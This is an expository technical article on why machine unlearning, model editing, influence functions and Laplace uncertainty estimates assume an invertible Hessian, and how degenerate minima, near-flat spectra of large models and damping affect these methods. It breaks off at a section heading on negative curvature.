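# Invertible-Hessian assumptions in machine unlearning, model editing and uncertainty estimation

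## What is an invertible Hessian, and why do these tools need one?

The Hessian of a function is the matrix of its second derivatives. For a neural network, the function is the training loss, a number that measures how badly the network fits its training data, and the Hessian describes how the loss curves as the network's weights (its adjustable parameters) change. A matrix is invertible if another matrix undoes its effect. When the Hessian at the end of training is invertible, one short formula estimates what weights training would have produced on slightly different data, and another estimates how far the weights could move while still fitting the data, both without retraining the network.

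Retraining a large network takes a lot of compute, so several families of tools build on these shortcuts: Laplace approximations, which attach uncertainty to predictions; elastic weight consolidation, which protects old skills while a network learns new ones; influence functions, which trace behaviour back to training examples; certified deletion and curvature-weighted forgetting, which remove the effect of chosen data; and model editors, which change particular facts or behaviours. Most of the derivations assume that training has ended at the bottom of a bowl in the loss, which is probably not true of large networks. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) recounts a proof that, for one class of sufficiently large networks, all the best weights form a single connected set.

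### Loss, gradient and curvature

Let θ be the list of all the weights and L(θ) the loss. The gradient ∇L is the list of first derivatives of the loss, one per weight. Training repeatedly moves the weights a small step against the gradient. A point where the gradient is zero is called a stationary point, and it can be a minimum, a maximum, or a saddle, where the loss rises in some directions and falls in others.

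To tell these apart one needs second derivatives. In one variable, Taylor's formula gives f(x + d) ≈ f(x) + f′(x)d + ½f″(x)d². With many weights, and a small change Δ from the trained weights θ*, it becomes

L(θ* + Δ) ≈ L(θ*) + ∇L(θ*)·Δ + ½ ΔᵀHΔ,

where H is the Hessian. This is the local quadratic approximation. At a stationary point the middle term vanishes and H alone decides what happens nearby.

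The eigenvectors of H are the directions that H stretches without turning, and the eigenvalues h_i are the stretching factors. Each eigenvalue is the second derivative of the loss in its eigenvector's direction, so a large eigenvalue means the loss curves sharply in that direction and a zero eigenvalue means it has no curvature there. H multiplies by h_i along each eigenvector and its inverse divides by h_i, so H has no inverse if even one eigenvalue is zero. If an eigenvalue is 0.001, the inverse magnifies its direction a thousandfold.

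### Two uses of the inverse

The first use is to predict how the minimum moves when someone adds a training example with loss ℓ and weight ε, so that the total loss is L + εℓ, and ε grows from zero. This prediction relies on the implicit function theorem, which applies to a system with as many equations as unknowns, where the equations depend on a parameter and one solution is known. If the matrix of derivatives of the equations with respect to the unknowns is invertible at that solution, then for each small change in the parameter there is exactly one solution close to the old one, and that solution moves smoothly as the parameter changes.

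Here the equations say that every component of the gradient is zero, the unknowns are the weights, and the matrix of derivatives is the Hessian. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, set out the remaining steps. The gradient stays at zero as the minimum moves, so its total derivative with respect to ε is zero as well:

H (dθ/dε) + ∇ℓ = 0, and therefore dθ/dε = −H⁻¹∇ℓ.

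Removing an example reverses the sign. Computing the full inverse would take on the order of d³ operations for d weights, but it isn't necessary. The inverse-Hessian-vector product H⁻¹∇ℓ is enough, and iterative solvers can approximate it.

The second use is describing uncertainty. The Bayesian posterior is the probability distribution over weights given the data. For n observations, it is proportional to the prior times exp(−nL), where L is the average negative log-likelihood. Replacing L with its local quadratic approximation and ignoring the prior gives a Gaussian centred on θ* with covariance (nH)⁻¹. Its variance along eigenvector i is 1/(n h_i), so the posterior is narrow in steep directions and wider in shallow ones. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, states the two conditions behind this classical result: a single best set of weights, and a Hessian with only positive eigenvalues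 there. Under these conditions, the posterior shrinks into a ball whose radius is of order n^(−1/2).

Both uses work on a bowl-shaped function such as Q(a,b) = (a − 1)² + ¼(b − 1)², whose only minimum is (1,1) and whose Hessian is diagonal with entries 2 and ½. Adding ε times a term whose gradient at (1,1) is (−1,−1) moves the minimum by about (½ε, 2ε), further along the shallow b direction than the steep a direction. The posterior has variance 1/(2n) along a and 2/n along b.

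### A loss with a valley

Now take the smallest "network" with two layers: a weight a, followed by a weight b, so that an input of 1 produces the output ab. With one training example whose label is 1, the squared-error loss is

L(a,b) = ½(ab − 1)².

Every point on the curve ab = 1 has zero loss, so the minima form a hyperbola and none of them is isolated. The Hessian has rows (b², 2ab − 1) and (2ab − 1, a²). At (1,1) both rows are (1,1), and the eigenvalues are 2, along (1,1), and 0, along (1,−1). The loss is flat along (1,−1) because raising a and lowering b by the same small amount leaves their product almost unchanged. A minimum like this one, whose Hessian has a zero eigenvalue and therefore no inverse, is called degenerate.

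At (2,½) the output is still 1, but the eigenvalues are 4.25 and 0. The non-zero eigenvalue is a² + b² everywhere on the curve, a special case of a lemma in *Product-Stability* (2026), and it grows without limit as the two weights become more unequal. So even the curvature in the steep direction does not measure anything about the function the network computes. *Unique Properties of Flat Minima in Deep Networks* (2020) shows that for a product of any number of single weights, the Hessian at a global minimum has just one non-zero eigenvalue, so longer chains add only flat directions.

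What becomes of the two uses? Add a second example with label 2 and weight ε. Its gradient at (1,1) is (−1,−1), the same push as in the bowl, and the equation for the moving minimum reads

da/dε + db/dε = 1,

twice over. That is one equation for two unknowns. The solutions (1,0), (0,1) and (½,½) are equally good, and so is (100,−99). The true minima have moved to a neighbouring hyperbola, with ab slightly above 1, and nothing in the loss picks a point on it.

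When H is not invertible, one option is the pseudo-inverse, which inverts H on the directions with non-zero curvature and is zero on the rest. Here it selects (½,½), the shortest move. Mlodozeniec and colleagues differentiated through the training process to see what gradient-based training itself does in this situation. Under their assumptions, the response settles to the pseudo-inverse answer plus a component in the null space (the set of directions that H sends to zero). They leave this component undetermined.

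In the toy case, all the solutions give the same rate of change for the output. At (1,1), the rate of change of ab is da/dε + db/dε, which equals 1 for each solution. A non-invertible Hessian may therefore be less of a problem for a tool that only needs to know how predictions change than for one that needs the new weights. This holds only for small changes in the weights. With ε = 0.01, the solution (100, −99) moves the weights to (2, 0.01), where the output is 0.02 instead of the 1.01 predicted by the rate of change.

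A push with a component along the flat direction is worse. If we subtract εa from the toy loss, the conditions at (1,1) become da/dε + db/dε = 1 and da/dε + db/dε = 0, which can't both hold. The new loss has no minimum for any positive ε, however small, because it decreases without bound as a grows along the curve ab = 1.

Uncertainty estimation fails in a different way. With n = 200 observations, the Gaussian has a standard deviation of 0.05 along (1,1), which is reasonable, and an infinite one along (1,−1). The weights that fit the data do extend without limit, but they follow the hyperbola, while the Gaussian spreads along a straight line. At the point (1 + t, 1 − t) on that line, the true loss is ½t⁴, which is negligible at t = 0.1 but rises to ½ at t = 1, where b is zero and the network outputs zero.

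### Four curvature matrices

*Position* (2025) notes that a network's Hessian usually has both positive and negative eigenvalues away from a minimum. Many algorithms cannot use a matrix with negative eigenvalues, so practitioners often substitute another matrix. Three substitutes are common, and the literature does not always distinguish them carefully.

*Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature (KFAC) From Scratch* (2025) explains the Gauss-Newton matrix G as the Hessian we get by replacing the network with its linear approximation around the current weights and leaving the loss function unchanged. G is the sum over examples of JᵀMJ, where J holds the derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to its weights and M is the Hessian of the loss with respect to those outputs. If the loss is convex in the outputs, as squared error and cross-entropy (the usual loss for classification) are,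 then G has no negative eigenvalues, but it can still have zero eigenvalues.

The Fisher matrix F is defined for a network whose output is a probability distribution over labels. It is the average outer product ggᵀ, where g is the gradient of the log-likelihood with respect to the weights and the labels are drawn from the model's own predictions. Equivalently, F is the curvature of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the predicted distribution changes when the weights do. The empirical Fisher is computed the same way, but with the labels in the dataset.

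If the toy network's output ab is taken as the mean of a Gaussian with variance 1, the gradient of the log-likelihood for a label y is (y − ab)(b, a). When labels are sampled from that Gaussian, (y − ab)² averages to 1, but for the real label, y = 1, it is (1 − ab)², which is zero at a perfect fit.

| Matrix | Rows at the minimum (1,1) | Rows at (3,1), where the output is 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Hessian | (1, 1) and (1, 1) | (1, 5) and (5, 9) |
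| Gauss-Newton | (1, 1) and (1, 1) | (1, 3) and (3, 9) |
| Fisher | (1, 1) and (1, 1) | (1, 3) and (3, 9) |
| Empirical Fisher | (0, 0) and (0, 0) | (4, 12) and (12, 36) |

The pattern in the table is fairly general. F equals G for squared error and cross-entropy when both matrices are averaged over the training inputs (*Low Rank Based Subspace Inference for the Laplace Approximation*, 2025). *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* (Kunstner, Balles and Hennig, 2019) extends this equality to exponential-family likelihoods in their natural parameters. It also bounds the gap between G and H by the size of the fitting errors, so G and H coincide when the model fits the data perfectly. In models such as logistic regression, where the second derivatives do not depend on the label, H = F at any weights (*On the interplay between noise and curvature*, 2019).

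The empirical Fisher is the odd one out. It approaches the true Fisher at a minimum only if the model can represent the process that generated the data and there is enough data relative to the model's capacity, and Kunstner and colleagues think both conditions unlikely to hold in practice. A very large network can fit every training example, in which case each gradient in the sum is close to zero and so is the matrix, whatever the real curvature. *On the interplay between noise and curvature* describes it as a measure of noise in the gradients, which seems the better reading. (Statisticians add to the muddle by using "empirical Fisher" for the matrix called F here.)

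None of the substitutes is invertible at (1,1) either. Gauss-Newton and Fisher have the same zero eigenvalue as the Hessian, and the empirical Fisher has two zero eigenvalues. The usual fix is damping, which adds a small positive number γ to every eigenvalue before inverting.

### Four assumptions in one phrase

A phrase like "at the optimum" usually implies that training has reached a stationary point, that the minimum is unique, that the Hessian is invertible there, and that the quadratic approximation stays accurate over the distance the weights will move. Each of these assumptions can fail on its own.

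Training often stops early, to save computation or to avoid overfitting. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) point out in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* that much of the change after retraining without an example then comes from the extra training rather than from the example's removal. Stopping early can also leave a Hessian invertible when further training would make it singular. At points of the toy loss where a = b, *State-Dependent Lyapunov Analysis of Rank-1 Matrix Factorization* (2026) gives eigenvalues that simplify to 3a² − 1 and 1 − a². At (0.9, 0.9) these are 1.43 and 0.19, so an inverse exists and magnifies the flat direction about five times. At (1.1, 1.1), on the other side of the valley, the second eigenvalue is −0.21, so the inverse flips the sign along that direction. Both small eigenvalues come from leftover fitting error and would shrink to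 zero with further training.

The formula does not need the minimum to be unique. If the two toy weights are tied so that a = b = w, the loss becomes ½(w² − 1)², which has minima at 1 and −1 and a second derivative of 4 at each. The formula can follow either one. Mlodozeniec and colleagues call it a misconception that influence functions need a convex loss. They say a strict local minimum is enough, though their theorem also requires the Hessian there to be invertible. *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do* (Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues, 2023) proves a similar result assuming only a non-singular Hessian. Uniqueness does matter for linking the formula to retraining from scratch. Schioppa and colleagues note that without it, a new run is not guaranteed to reach the minimum the formula has been following.

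The Hessian can also lack an inverse when the minimum is unique. The function w⁴ has a single minimum at zero, where its second derivative is zero. Subtracting 0.004w moves the minimum to 0.1, a shift 25 times as large as the coefficient 0.004, and this ratio grows without limit as the coefficient shrinks. The minimum moves continuously, but when the coefficient is zero it has no finite rate of change that a formula could give.

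The last test is whether the quadratic approximates the loss well. The Rosenbrock function (1 − x)² + 10(y − x²)², which *Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature (KFAC) From Scratch* uses as a worked example, passes the other three tests: it has one stationary point, a unique minimum at (1, 1), and an invertible Hessian there, with eigenvalues of about 101.6 and 0.39. But its valley is curved, so the quadratic becomes less accurate farther from the minimum. At (1.1, 1.2), roughly along the shallow direction, the quadratic gives a loss of 0.010, while the true loss is 0.011. At (2, 3), ten times as far from the minimum, it gives 1, while the true loss is 11. Small eigenvalues make this worse because the inverse Hessian produces the longest steps in the directions with the least curvature.

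How much this last failure matters depends on how far the weights move. Bae and colleagues compared influence estimates with a modified form of retraining that keeps the weights and predictions near their trained values. For most networks, the error from linearising was at least an order of magnitude smaller than the gaps between this modified retraining and ordinary retraining. Schioppa and colleagues instead followed training on a slightly altered loss, and found that the weights drift away from the original run until the first-order formula stops being useful. They argue that the formula describes a limited number of fine-tuning steps, not a full retraining. The two findings are compatible because Bae and colleagues measured accuracy close to the starting point, while Schioppa and colleagues measured what happens as the weights move away from it.

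## How flat are the minima of real networks?

The loss of a trained network has close to no curvature along almost every direction that researchers have measured. It is less clear how many of these directions are exactly flat. The architecture alone guarantees that some directions have exactly zero curvature, but they are a small fraction of the nearly flat directions measured.

### Where exact flatness comes from

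In the toy loss, doubling a and halving b leaves the output unchanged. The same rescaling works in a network of ReLU units, which pass positive inputs through and replace negative ones with zero. Doubling all the weights going into one unit and halving all the weights coming out of it doesn't change the function the network computes, so each such unit adds one flat direction.

Two weight matrices with no activation between them can be changed in more ways without affecting the output. The output depends only on their product W₂W₁, which stays the same if W₂ is replaced by W₂A⁻¹ and W₁ by AW₁ for any invertible matrix A. If the layer between them has k units and both matrices have rank k, this gives k² flat directions. In a transformer, the value and output matrices of every standard attention head form such a pair. With 12 layers of 16 heads, each 64 wide, these pairs give about 786,000 flat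 directions, which is only about half a percent of the roughly 150 million weights in a model of this shape.

Training can add more flat directions. A ReLU unit that outputs zero on every training example is dead, and small changes to its weights don't change the loss. *Zero loss guarantees and explicit minimizers for generic overparametrized Deep Learning networks* (2025) points out that when a whole layer is dead on all the data, the derivative of the outputs with respect to the weights loses rank. If two units have the same incoming weights, raising the outgoing weight of one and lowering that of the other by the same amount also leaves the loss unchanged. Levine describes a matrix case in which a zero column in one weight matrix leaves the corresponding row of the previous matrix free to take any value. *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning* (2026) uses symmetries of the learning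 problem to split the Hessian into blocks, and derives lower bounds on the dimension of its null space at global minima.

Flat directions also appear when there are more weights than constraints. At a perfect fit the Hessian equals the Gauss-Newton matrix, whose rank is at most the number of training examples times the number of outputs, so a model with more weights than that must have flat directions. This argument works well for a large image classifier with a modest training set, but it doesn't apply to language models. A model with 168 million weights trained on 3 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), each with 8,192 possible values, has far more constraints than weights.

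### How many directions have curvature?

The most exact answers are for deep linear networks, which have several layers and no activations. Singh, Bachmann and Hofmann (2021) proved in *Analytic Insights into Structure and Rank of Neural Network Hessian Maps* that the Gauss-Newton matrix of such a network has rank q(r + K − q), where r is the rank of the input covariance, K is the number of outputs, and q is the smallest of r, K and the hidden widths. In the toy network r, K and q all equal 1, which gives the rank of 1 found at (1,1). The full Hessian also includes a term proportional to the fitting errors. They proved an upper bound on the full Hessian's rank, and in experiments with complete Hessians in double precision the rank was always 2qM − Lq² + q(r + K), where M is the total hidden width and L is the number of weight matrices.

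A linear network with 784 inputs, two hidden layers of 1,000 units and 10 outputs has 1,794,000 weights. If the inputs have full rank, the Hessian has rank 47,640 at the start of training and 7,840 at a perfect minimum. Such a network can only express a 784-by-10 matrix, which has 7,840 entries. The rank falls because the part of the Hessian that depends on the prediction errors vanishes at a perfect minimum, as *Depth, Not Data* (2026) also notes for deep linear networks.

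With tanh units (a smooth S-shaped activation), Singh and colleagues found many tiny eigenvalues where the linear network has exact zeros. The linear formula still gave a good estimate of how many eigenvalues mattered. For a small ReLU network, keeping only that many of the top eigenvectors reproduced the Hessian to within 0.002%. They could prove only a much weaker bound, for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units. In that case, the Hessian's rank at a minimum is at most the number of weights attached to active units, minus one for each active unit, which is the same count the rescaling argument gives.

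The Hessian of a real network has few eigenvalues that are provably zero but many that are close to zero, so its reported rank depends on the threshold the researcher uses to count an eigenvalue as zero. *The Hessian perspective into the Nature of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) attributes the difficulty of establishing degeneracy by experiment to this choice of threshold.

### Measured spectra

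The Hessian of a model with d parameters has d² entries, which is too many to store for a large model. Researchers instead compute its products with vectors, each of which takes about as much computation as a few gradients, and use them in the Lanczos algorithm. After m products, the algorithm returns m numbers called Ritz values, each with a weight. A Ritz value represents a group of eigenvalues, and its weight estimates the share of all eigenvalues in that group. Estimates of the most extreme eigenvalues become accurate after a few steps, but those of eigenvalues near zero take many.

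Singh and colleagues credit Sagun and colleagues, who studied small networks in 2016 and 2017, with describing the Hessian as having a bulk of eigenvalues around zero and a few large outliers. Later work on image classifiers found roughly as many outliers as classes.

In *HessFormer*, Granziol (2025) estimated the Hessian spectrum of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. On a quarter of the WikiText dataset, ten Lanczos steps gave Ritz values from about −82,000 to 21,000. One value, 0.0145, had a weight of 1.0000, and the other nine weights add up to about 7 × 10⁻¹⁰, which corresponds to some 50 directions out of 70 billion. On a 1% sample of news text, the near-zero value was about 0.000001. Ten steps are too few to show how the bulk of the spectrum is spread, and Granziol leaves open whether the Hessian truly has low rank or "just has very many nearly flat directions".

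The large negative eigenvalues are odd for a trained model, since the Hessian has none at a minimum. The choice of data may partly explain them. For Pythia-12B, whose training data is public, the negative eigenvalues disappeared when Granziol used a larger sample of that data, but large ones remained on text from elsewhere. A checkpoint can therefore be close to a minimum of its training loss and at a saddle of the loss on another dataset, which matters for any tool that computes curvature on whatever data is available. In *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, Granziol and Juarev (2026) also found very large negative eigenvalues in OpenAI's 120-billion-parameter open-weight model, again on WikiText. They don't know what data OpenAI trained on, so the cause is unclear.

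Numerical error limits how small an eigenvalue we can detect. Granziol and Juarev compute Hessian-vector products by shifting the weights slightly and comparing gradients. They put the typical error at around 10⁻⁵ in 32-bit arithmetic and 10⁻² in the 16-bit format bfloat16. For Pythia-160M, clear outliers appeared in the spectrum with shifts between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³, but with shifts of 10⁻⁵ or 10⁻² the spectrum looked like that of a random matrix.

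The best-resolved spectrum of a language model so far comes from a much smaller model. In *A Defense of the Quadratic Model*, Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026) trained a 150-million-parameter transformer (168 million with its embeddings) on 3 billion tokens and ran 1,200 Lanczos steps, which resolved eigenvalues down to roughly 1.5 million times smaller than the largest. At small and medium batch sizes, the spectrum has a head with about as many eigenvalues as the vocabulary has tokens (8,192), followed by a long tail. In the tail, the i-th eigenvalue falls roughly as i^(−0.96) for the Gauss-Newton matrix and i^(−0.65) for the Hessian. Even at the faster rate, the ten-millionth eigenvalue is only about 80 times smaller than the hundred-thousandth. The tail has no gap that would separate important directions from unimportant ones.

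Meterez and colleagues also found negative eigenvalues. When they rescaled the Hessian the way the Adam optimiser rescales gradients, the negative eigenvalues were as large in magnitude as the positive ones at a batch size of 64, and much larger at 1,024. The directions of negative curvature lay almost entirely in one type of layer, and the team suspects that nearly dead units are the cause. Whether a study reports negative curvature can depend on which eigenvalues it counts. *Loss Landscape Features That Make Adam Stall* (2026) excludes eigenvalues smaller than a thousandth of the largest, to avoid counting noise in the bulk. That is sensible for studying optimisers, but a network could have millions of slightly negative eigenvalues and still be reported as having none.

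The local quadratic approximation can still be useful. Meterez and colleagues replaced the true loss with a quadratic built from the Gauss-Newton matrix and continued training. When they started 90% of the way through the original run, the quadratic predicted the fall in loss to within 10% for another 8 to 10% of the training budget. When they started halfway through, it stayed that accurate for less than 2% of the budget. However, accurate loss predictions are weak evidence about the flat directions, because those directions hardly affect the loss.

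### Measuring flatness by volume

Eigenvalues ignore everything the loss does beyond second order. Singular learning theory, a Bayesian theory due to the statistician Sumio Watanabe, uses volume instead. Let v(ε) be the volume of weights, weighted by the prior, whose loss is within ε of the minimum. (In this formula ε is a tolerated loss, not the weight on an added training example.) As ε shrinks towards zero,

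v(ε) ~ c ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1),

where c is a constant, λ is the learning coefficient and the whole number m is the multiplicity, which is 1 in the simplest cases. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, describe λ as the number of bits it takes to specify weights that are half again closer to the optimum. When m is 1, each halving of ε divides the volume by 2^λ.

For the loss w², the condition w² ≤ ε gives an interval of length 2√ε, so the exponent of ε is λ = ½. For the bowl Q(a,b) = (a − 1)² + ¼(b − 1)², the condition Q ≤ ε gives an ellipse of area 2πε, so λ = 1. In general, a minimum with d weights and an invertible Hessian has λ = d/2.

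The toy loss ½(ab − 1)² is within ε of zero when ab is within √(2ε) of 1. If a is restricted to values between ½ and 2, the allowed values of b for each a fill an interval of length 2√(2ε)/a, and the total area is 2√(2ε) · ln 4, or about 3.9√ε. The area scales as ε^½, so λ = ½, half the value for a bowl with the same number of weights. λ is ½ everywhere along the valley, even though the Hessian's nonzero eigenvalue, a² + b², changes from point to point. A smooth, invertible change of coordinates can also alter the eigenvalues but not λ. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) lists this as an advantage over Hessian-based measures of flatness.

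The loss a²b² shows where the logarithm comes from. Its minima are the two axes, which cross at the origin. On the square from −1 to 1, the region where a²b² ≤ ε has area 4√ε(1 + ½ log(1/ε)), so λ is again ½ but m is 2. The Hessian is zero at the origin, so it suggests that the loss is flat in every direction there, but only movement along an axis leaves the loss unchanged.

Muta and Imaizumi (2026), in *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models*, prove that the rank of the Hessian is at most 2λ at any local minimum of an analytic expected loss. The toy loss meets this bound exactly, with rank 1 and λ = ½. The rank is 0 both at the crossing in a²b², where 2λ is 1, and at the minimum of w⁴, where 2λ is ½. A small λ therefore guarantees a low-rank Hessian, but the converse doesn't hold.

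Exact values of λ are known for a few kinds of network. For two-layer networks that square their hidden units, Cullen and colleagues derive a λ of half the number of hidden units times (inputs + outputs − 1), under assumptions that hold for typical solutions of moderate width. For addition modulo 97, with 194 inputs, 97 outputs and 512 hidden units, λ is 74,240, compared with 74,496 for a regular model with the same number of weights. The difference is ½ for each hidden unit and comes from that unit's rescaling direction. Solutions with dead or duplicate units can have a much lower λ. For example, the formula gives 14,500 if only 100 units are distinct and active.

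### Estimating λ at a checkpoint

For a large network the only practical route is sampling. The usual estimator draws weights from around a checkpoint θ* and records how much worse they are on average:

λ̂ = nβ × (average of L(θ) − L(θ*)).

Wang and Murfet draw θ with density proportional to exp(−nβL(θ) − ½κ‖θ − θ*‖²). They write γ for κ, but γ is the damping term here. Setting β to its theoretical value of 1/log n spreads the samples out, and κ pulls them back towards the checkpoint θ*. The sampler is gradient descent on small batches of data with random noise added at every step.

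If the loss is exactly quadratic around the checkpoint, a short Gaussian calculation gives

λ̂ = ½ Σ h_i / (h_i + κ/(nβ)).

Without the ½, this sum is MacKay's effective dimension, which Muta and Imaizumi note cannot exceed the rank of the Hessian. A direction with curvature well above κ/(nβ) contributes about ½ to λ̂, and one well below it contributes almost nothing. Suppose the eigenvalues are 1, 10⁻³ and 10⁻⁶ and the cut-off κ/(nβ) is 10⁻³. Then λ̂ is 0.75, although the true λ is 1.5, because all three eigenvalues are positive. The estimator measures flatness at a resolution the researcher chooses, which may be more useful than the exponent in the definition but is a different quantity.

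Negative curvature can make λ̂ negative, because a slightly negative eigenvalue subtracts from the sum and a strongly negative one lets the samples move far away to regions of lower loss. Levine notes that the definition also fails at a saddle, where the volume of nearby weights with equal or lower loss does not shrink to zero.

Most reported results compare estimates of λ between checkpoints and don't depend on its absolute value. According to Levine, these estimates jump at particular moments in training, which researchers interpret as new internal structure forming, though this work is mostly on fairly small networks and has had only preliminary validation. Cullen and colleagues found that the estimates track when a network trained on modular addition begins to generalise. Such comparisons can still be valid if λ̂ is biased, as long as the bias is similar at each checkpoint.

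### Is exact flatness the right thing to study?

Weight decay, a common penalty on the size of the weights, removes some exact zeros. Add ½η(a² + b²) to the toy loss, with η between 0 and 1, and the valley disappears. The only minima left have a = b and ab = 1 − η, and the eigenvalues there are 2 − 2η and 2η. With η = 0.01 the flat direction has a curvature of 0.02, so an inverse exists and magnifies that direction fifty times. But this curvature comes entirely from the penalty and holds no information about the data. (Meterez and colleagues trained without weight decay, so their small eigenvalues have another origin.)

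The penalty doesn't remove every flat direction. If no activation separates W₁ and W₂, one can still insert a rotation and its inverse between them, because rotations don't change the size of the weights. A full-rank pair with k units in between keeps k(k − 1)/2 of its k² flat directions. For the 64-wide attention heads above, that is 2,016 of 4,096.

Exact flatness may be the wrong idealisation. In *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, Vaintrob accepts that singular learning theory is correct in the limit of infinite data, but doubts that real networks are near that limit. Apart from small contributions forced by the architecture, exact singularities are infinitely rare among loss functions, and almost any imperfection in how the network represents its task will destroy them. The resulting loss has very small positive curvature, so the infinite-data theory predicts regular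 behaviour.

The exponent λ can describe how the volume shrinks only at extremely small loss tolerances. For example, the one-weight loss w⁴ + 10⁻⁶w² has a positive second derivative at zero, so λ = ½. But the w² term dominates only when |w| is below 0.001, where the loss is about 10⁻¹² or less. At any larger tolerance, the volume shrinks as if λ were ¼. A Bayesian posterior based on n observations spreads over losses of around 1/n above the minimum, so it would take far more than a trillion observations to detect the true exponent.

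With one weight, the approximate singularity gives the right answer for any realistic n, but Vaintrob argues that this fails with many weights, and gives two cases. The first is modular addition with squared-error loss, where an analysis from statistical physics predicts the Bayesian behaviour and experiments agree. The leading term in that analysis is an integral over a whole distribution of neurons and doesn't come from the neighbourhood of any singularity. The second is learning two matrices whose product should equal a given weight matrix. Singular learning theory makes a special prediction if some of the given matrix's singular values (the factors by which a matrix stretches its main directions) are exactly zero and the rest are well clear of zero. In real weight matrices, most singular values roughly follow a power law, i^(−α) with α between 0.3 and 0.5. With α = 0.4, the thousandth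 is 0.063 and the ten-thousandth is 0.025, with no gap in between. Vaintrob reports that the theory then gets even the rate of growth with n wrong.

Vaintrob only outlines the calculation for this last case, so it deserves less weight than the modular addition result. The calculation assumes that the singular values of weight matrices decay without a gap. This fits the measurements by Meterez and colleagues, who found the same kind of decay, though in Hessian eigenvalues. Vaintrob still values the sampling experiments and would keep λ̂ as a measured property of the network, without assuming that a nearby singularity explains it. That seems right, particularly because the theory describes Bayesian posteriors, not gradient descent, and Wang and Murfet call the link between the two "a hypothesis rather than a theorem".

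### Zero, small and negative curvature

For tools that invert the Hessian, the sign and size of each eigenvalue matter more than overall flatness. If the gradient has a component of 0.01 along an eigenvector with eigenvalue h, the inverse-Hessian formula moves the weights by −0.01/h in that direction.

If h is 0.001, the move is −10, which is probably far outside the region where the quadratic is accurate, and an error of 0.0005 in h could double the move. If h is −0.001, the move is +10, which leads uphill to the maximum of the quadratic along that line, and the Gaussian approximation to the posterior would have a negative variance. If h is exactly zero, no move solves the equation, as with the push along the valley of the toy loss. If h were zero and the gradient had no component in that direction, any move would solve it.

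In Granziol's measurement on news text, one Ritz value of about 0.000001 represents nearly all of the model's 70 billion directions. Any of these directions could belong to any of the three cases.

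## What does damping change in the answer?

Damping adds a constant γ to every eigenvalue of the Hessian before inverting it. Papers usually present this as a way to make sure the inverse exists, but γ also determines the answer in every direction whose curvature is small compared with γ. In a large network, that can be nearly every direction.

Let g be the gradient of the term we add to the loss, and g_i its component along eigenvector i. The undamped formula moves the weights by −g_i/h_i in that direction and the damped one by −g_i/(h_i + γ), so damping keeps a fraction h_i/(h_i + γ) of the move. With γ = 0.01, damping keeps 99.5% of the move where the curvature h_i is 2, half where it is 0.01 and 9% where it is 0.001.

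When the curvature is closer to zero, γ largely determines the move. For the earlier gradient component of 0.01, curvatures of 0.001, −0.001 and zero gave a move of −10, a move of +10 and no solution without damping. With γ = 0.01, the three moves are −0.91, −1.11 and −1. All of them are close to −0.01/γ, which doesn't depend on the curvature.

### A penalty centred on the trained weights

Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*, derive damping from a penalty on moving away from the trained weights θ*. For a step Δ, we minimise

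g·Δ + ½ ΔᵀHΔ + ½γ‖Δ‖².

Setting the derivative to zero gives (H + γI)Δ = −g, which is the damped formula. It is therefore the correct first-order answer for a different loss, L(θ) + ½γ‖θ − θ*‖². For the toy loss trained to (1,1), this penalty removes the valley and leaves an isolated minimum at (1,1) with eigenvalues 2 + γ and γ. The implicit function theorem applies again, but to a loss that nobody trained on. (Weight decay also adds a multiple of the identity to the Hessian, but it pulls the weights towards zero, and it acts during training.)

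Wei and colleagues interpret the penalty as a trust region, a neighbourhood of θ* in which the quadratic approximation is reasonably accurate. If H + γI has only positive eigenvalues, the damped step minimises the quadratic among all steps no longer than itself. However, doubling g doubles the step, so a fixed γ does not keep the weights within a fixed distance of θ*.

In Bayesian terms, the penalty is a Gaussian prior centred on θ*. With n observations and prior variance σ², γ = 1/(nσ²). For γ = 0.01 and n = 200, the standard deviation along the flat direction of the toy loss falls from infinity to 0.71, which is just the standard deviation of the prior. This interpretation is loose, since a real prior would not be centred on weights learned from the data.

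Damping also resembles early stopping. Suppose we start at θ* and take J steps of gradient descent, with step size α, on the perturbed quadratic. Ma and Nyarko (2025), in *Scalable Data Attribution via Forward-Only Test-Time Inference*, give a closed form for the result. Without damping, it is a move along eigenvector i of

−g_i (1 − (1 − αh_i)^J) / h_i.

In steep directions the power term is close to zero, so the move is about −g_i/h_i. In flat directions the move is about −αJg_i, as if γ were 1/(αJ). In between, stopping early matches damping only roughly. With x = αJh_i, stopping early keeps a fraction of about 1 − e^(−x) of the full move −g_i/h_i and damping keeps x/(1 + x), and these fractions differ by up to about 0.2.

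Some experiments fit this reading. Wei and colleagues trained models a little further, with and without one example, and compared the change in test loss with several attribution formulas. When γ is far larger than every eigenvalue, the damped formula reduces to a plain dot product of gradients divided by γ. This dot product was among the best matches early in the further training, but it got worse as training went on. Formulas that used curvature, with γ = 0.01, held up better over time but never matched as closely as the dot product did at its best. Under this reading, a large γ should suit short training and a small γ should suit long training, but that doesn't explain why the curvature formulas had a lower peak.

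### A push along the valley

Suppose we add εa to the toy loss at (1,1). The gradient of a is (1,0), which has a component of 0.707 along both the steep direction (1,1) and the flat direction (1,−1). As before, the undamped equations have no solution. With γ = 0.01, the damped formula gives a response of size 0.707/2.01 ≈ 0.35 per unit of ε in the steep direction and 0.707/0.01 = 70.7 in the flat one. Reducing γ to 0.001 hardly changes the steep response but increases the flat one to 707.

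Even a small ε can then move the weights too far for the linear formula to be accurate. For ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.01, the predicted weights are about (0.498, 1.498). The linear formula gives an output of 0.995 at those weights, but their product is 0.745.

This problem arises only when the loss includes a term that depends on the weights other than through the output ab, such as a penalty on a alone. Examples that affect the loss only through ab don't cause it, because their gradients at (1,1) are multiples of (1,1).

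### When the curvature is negative

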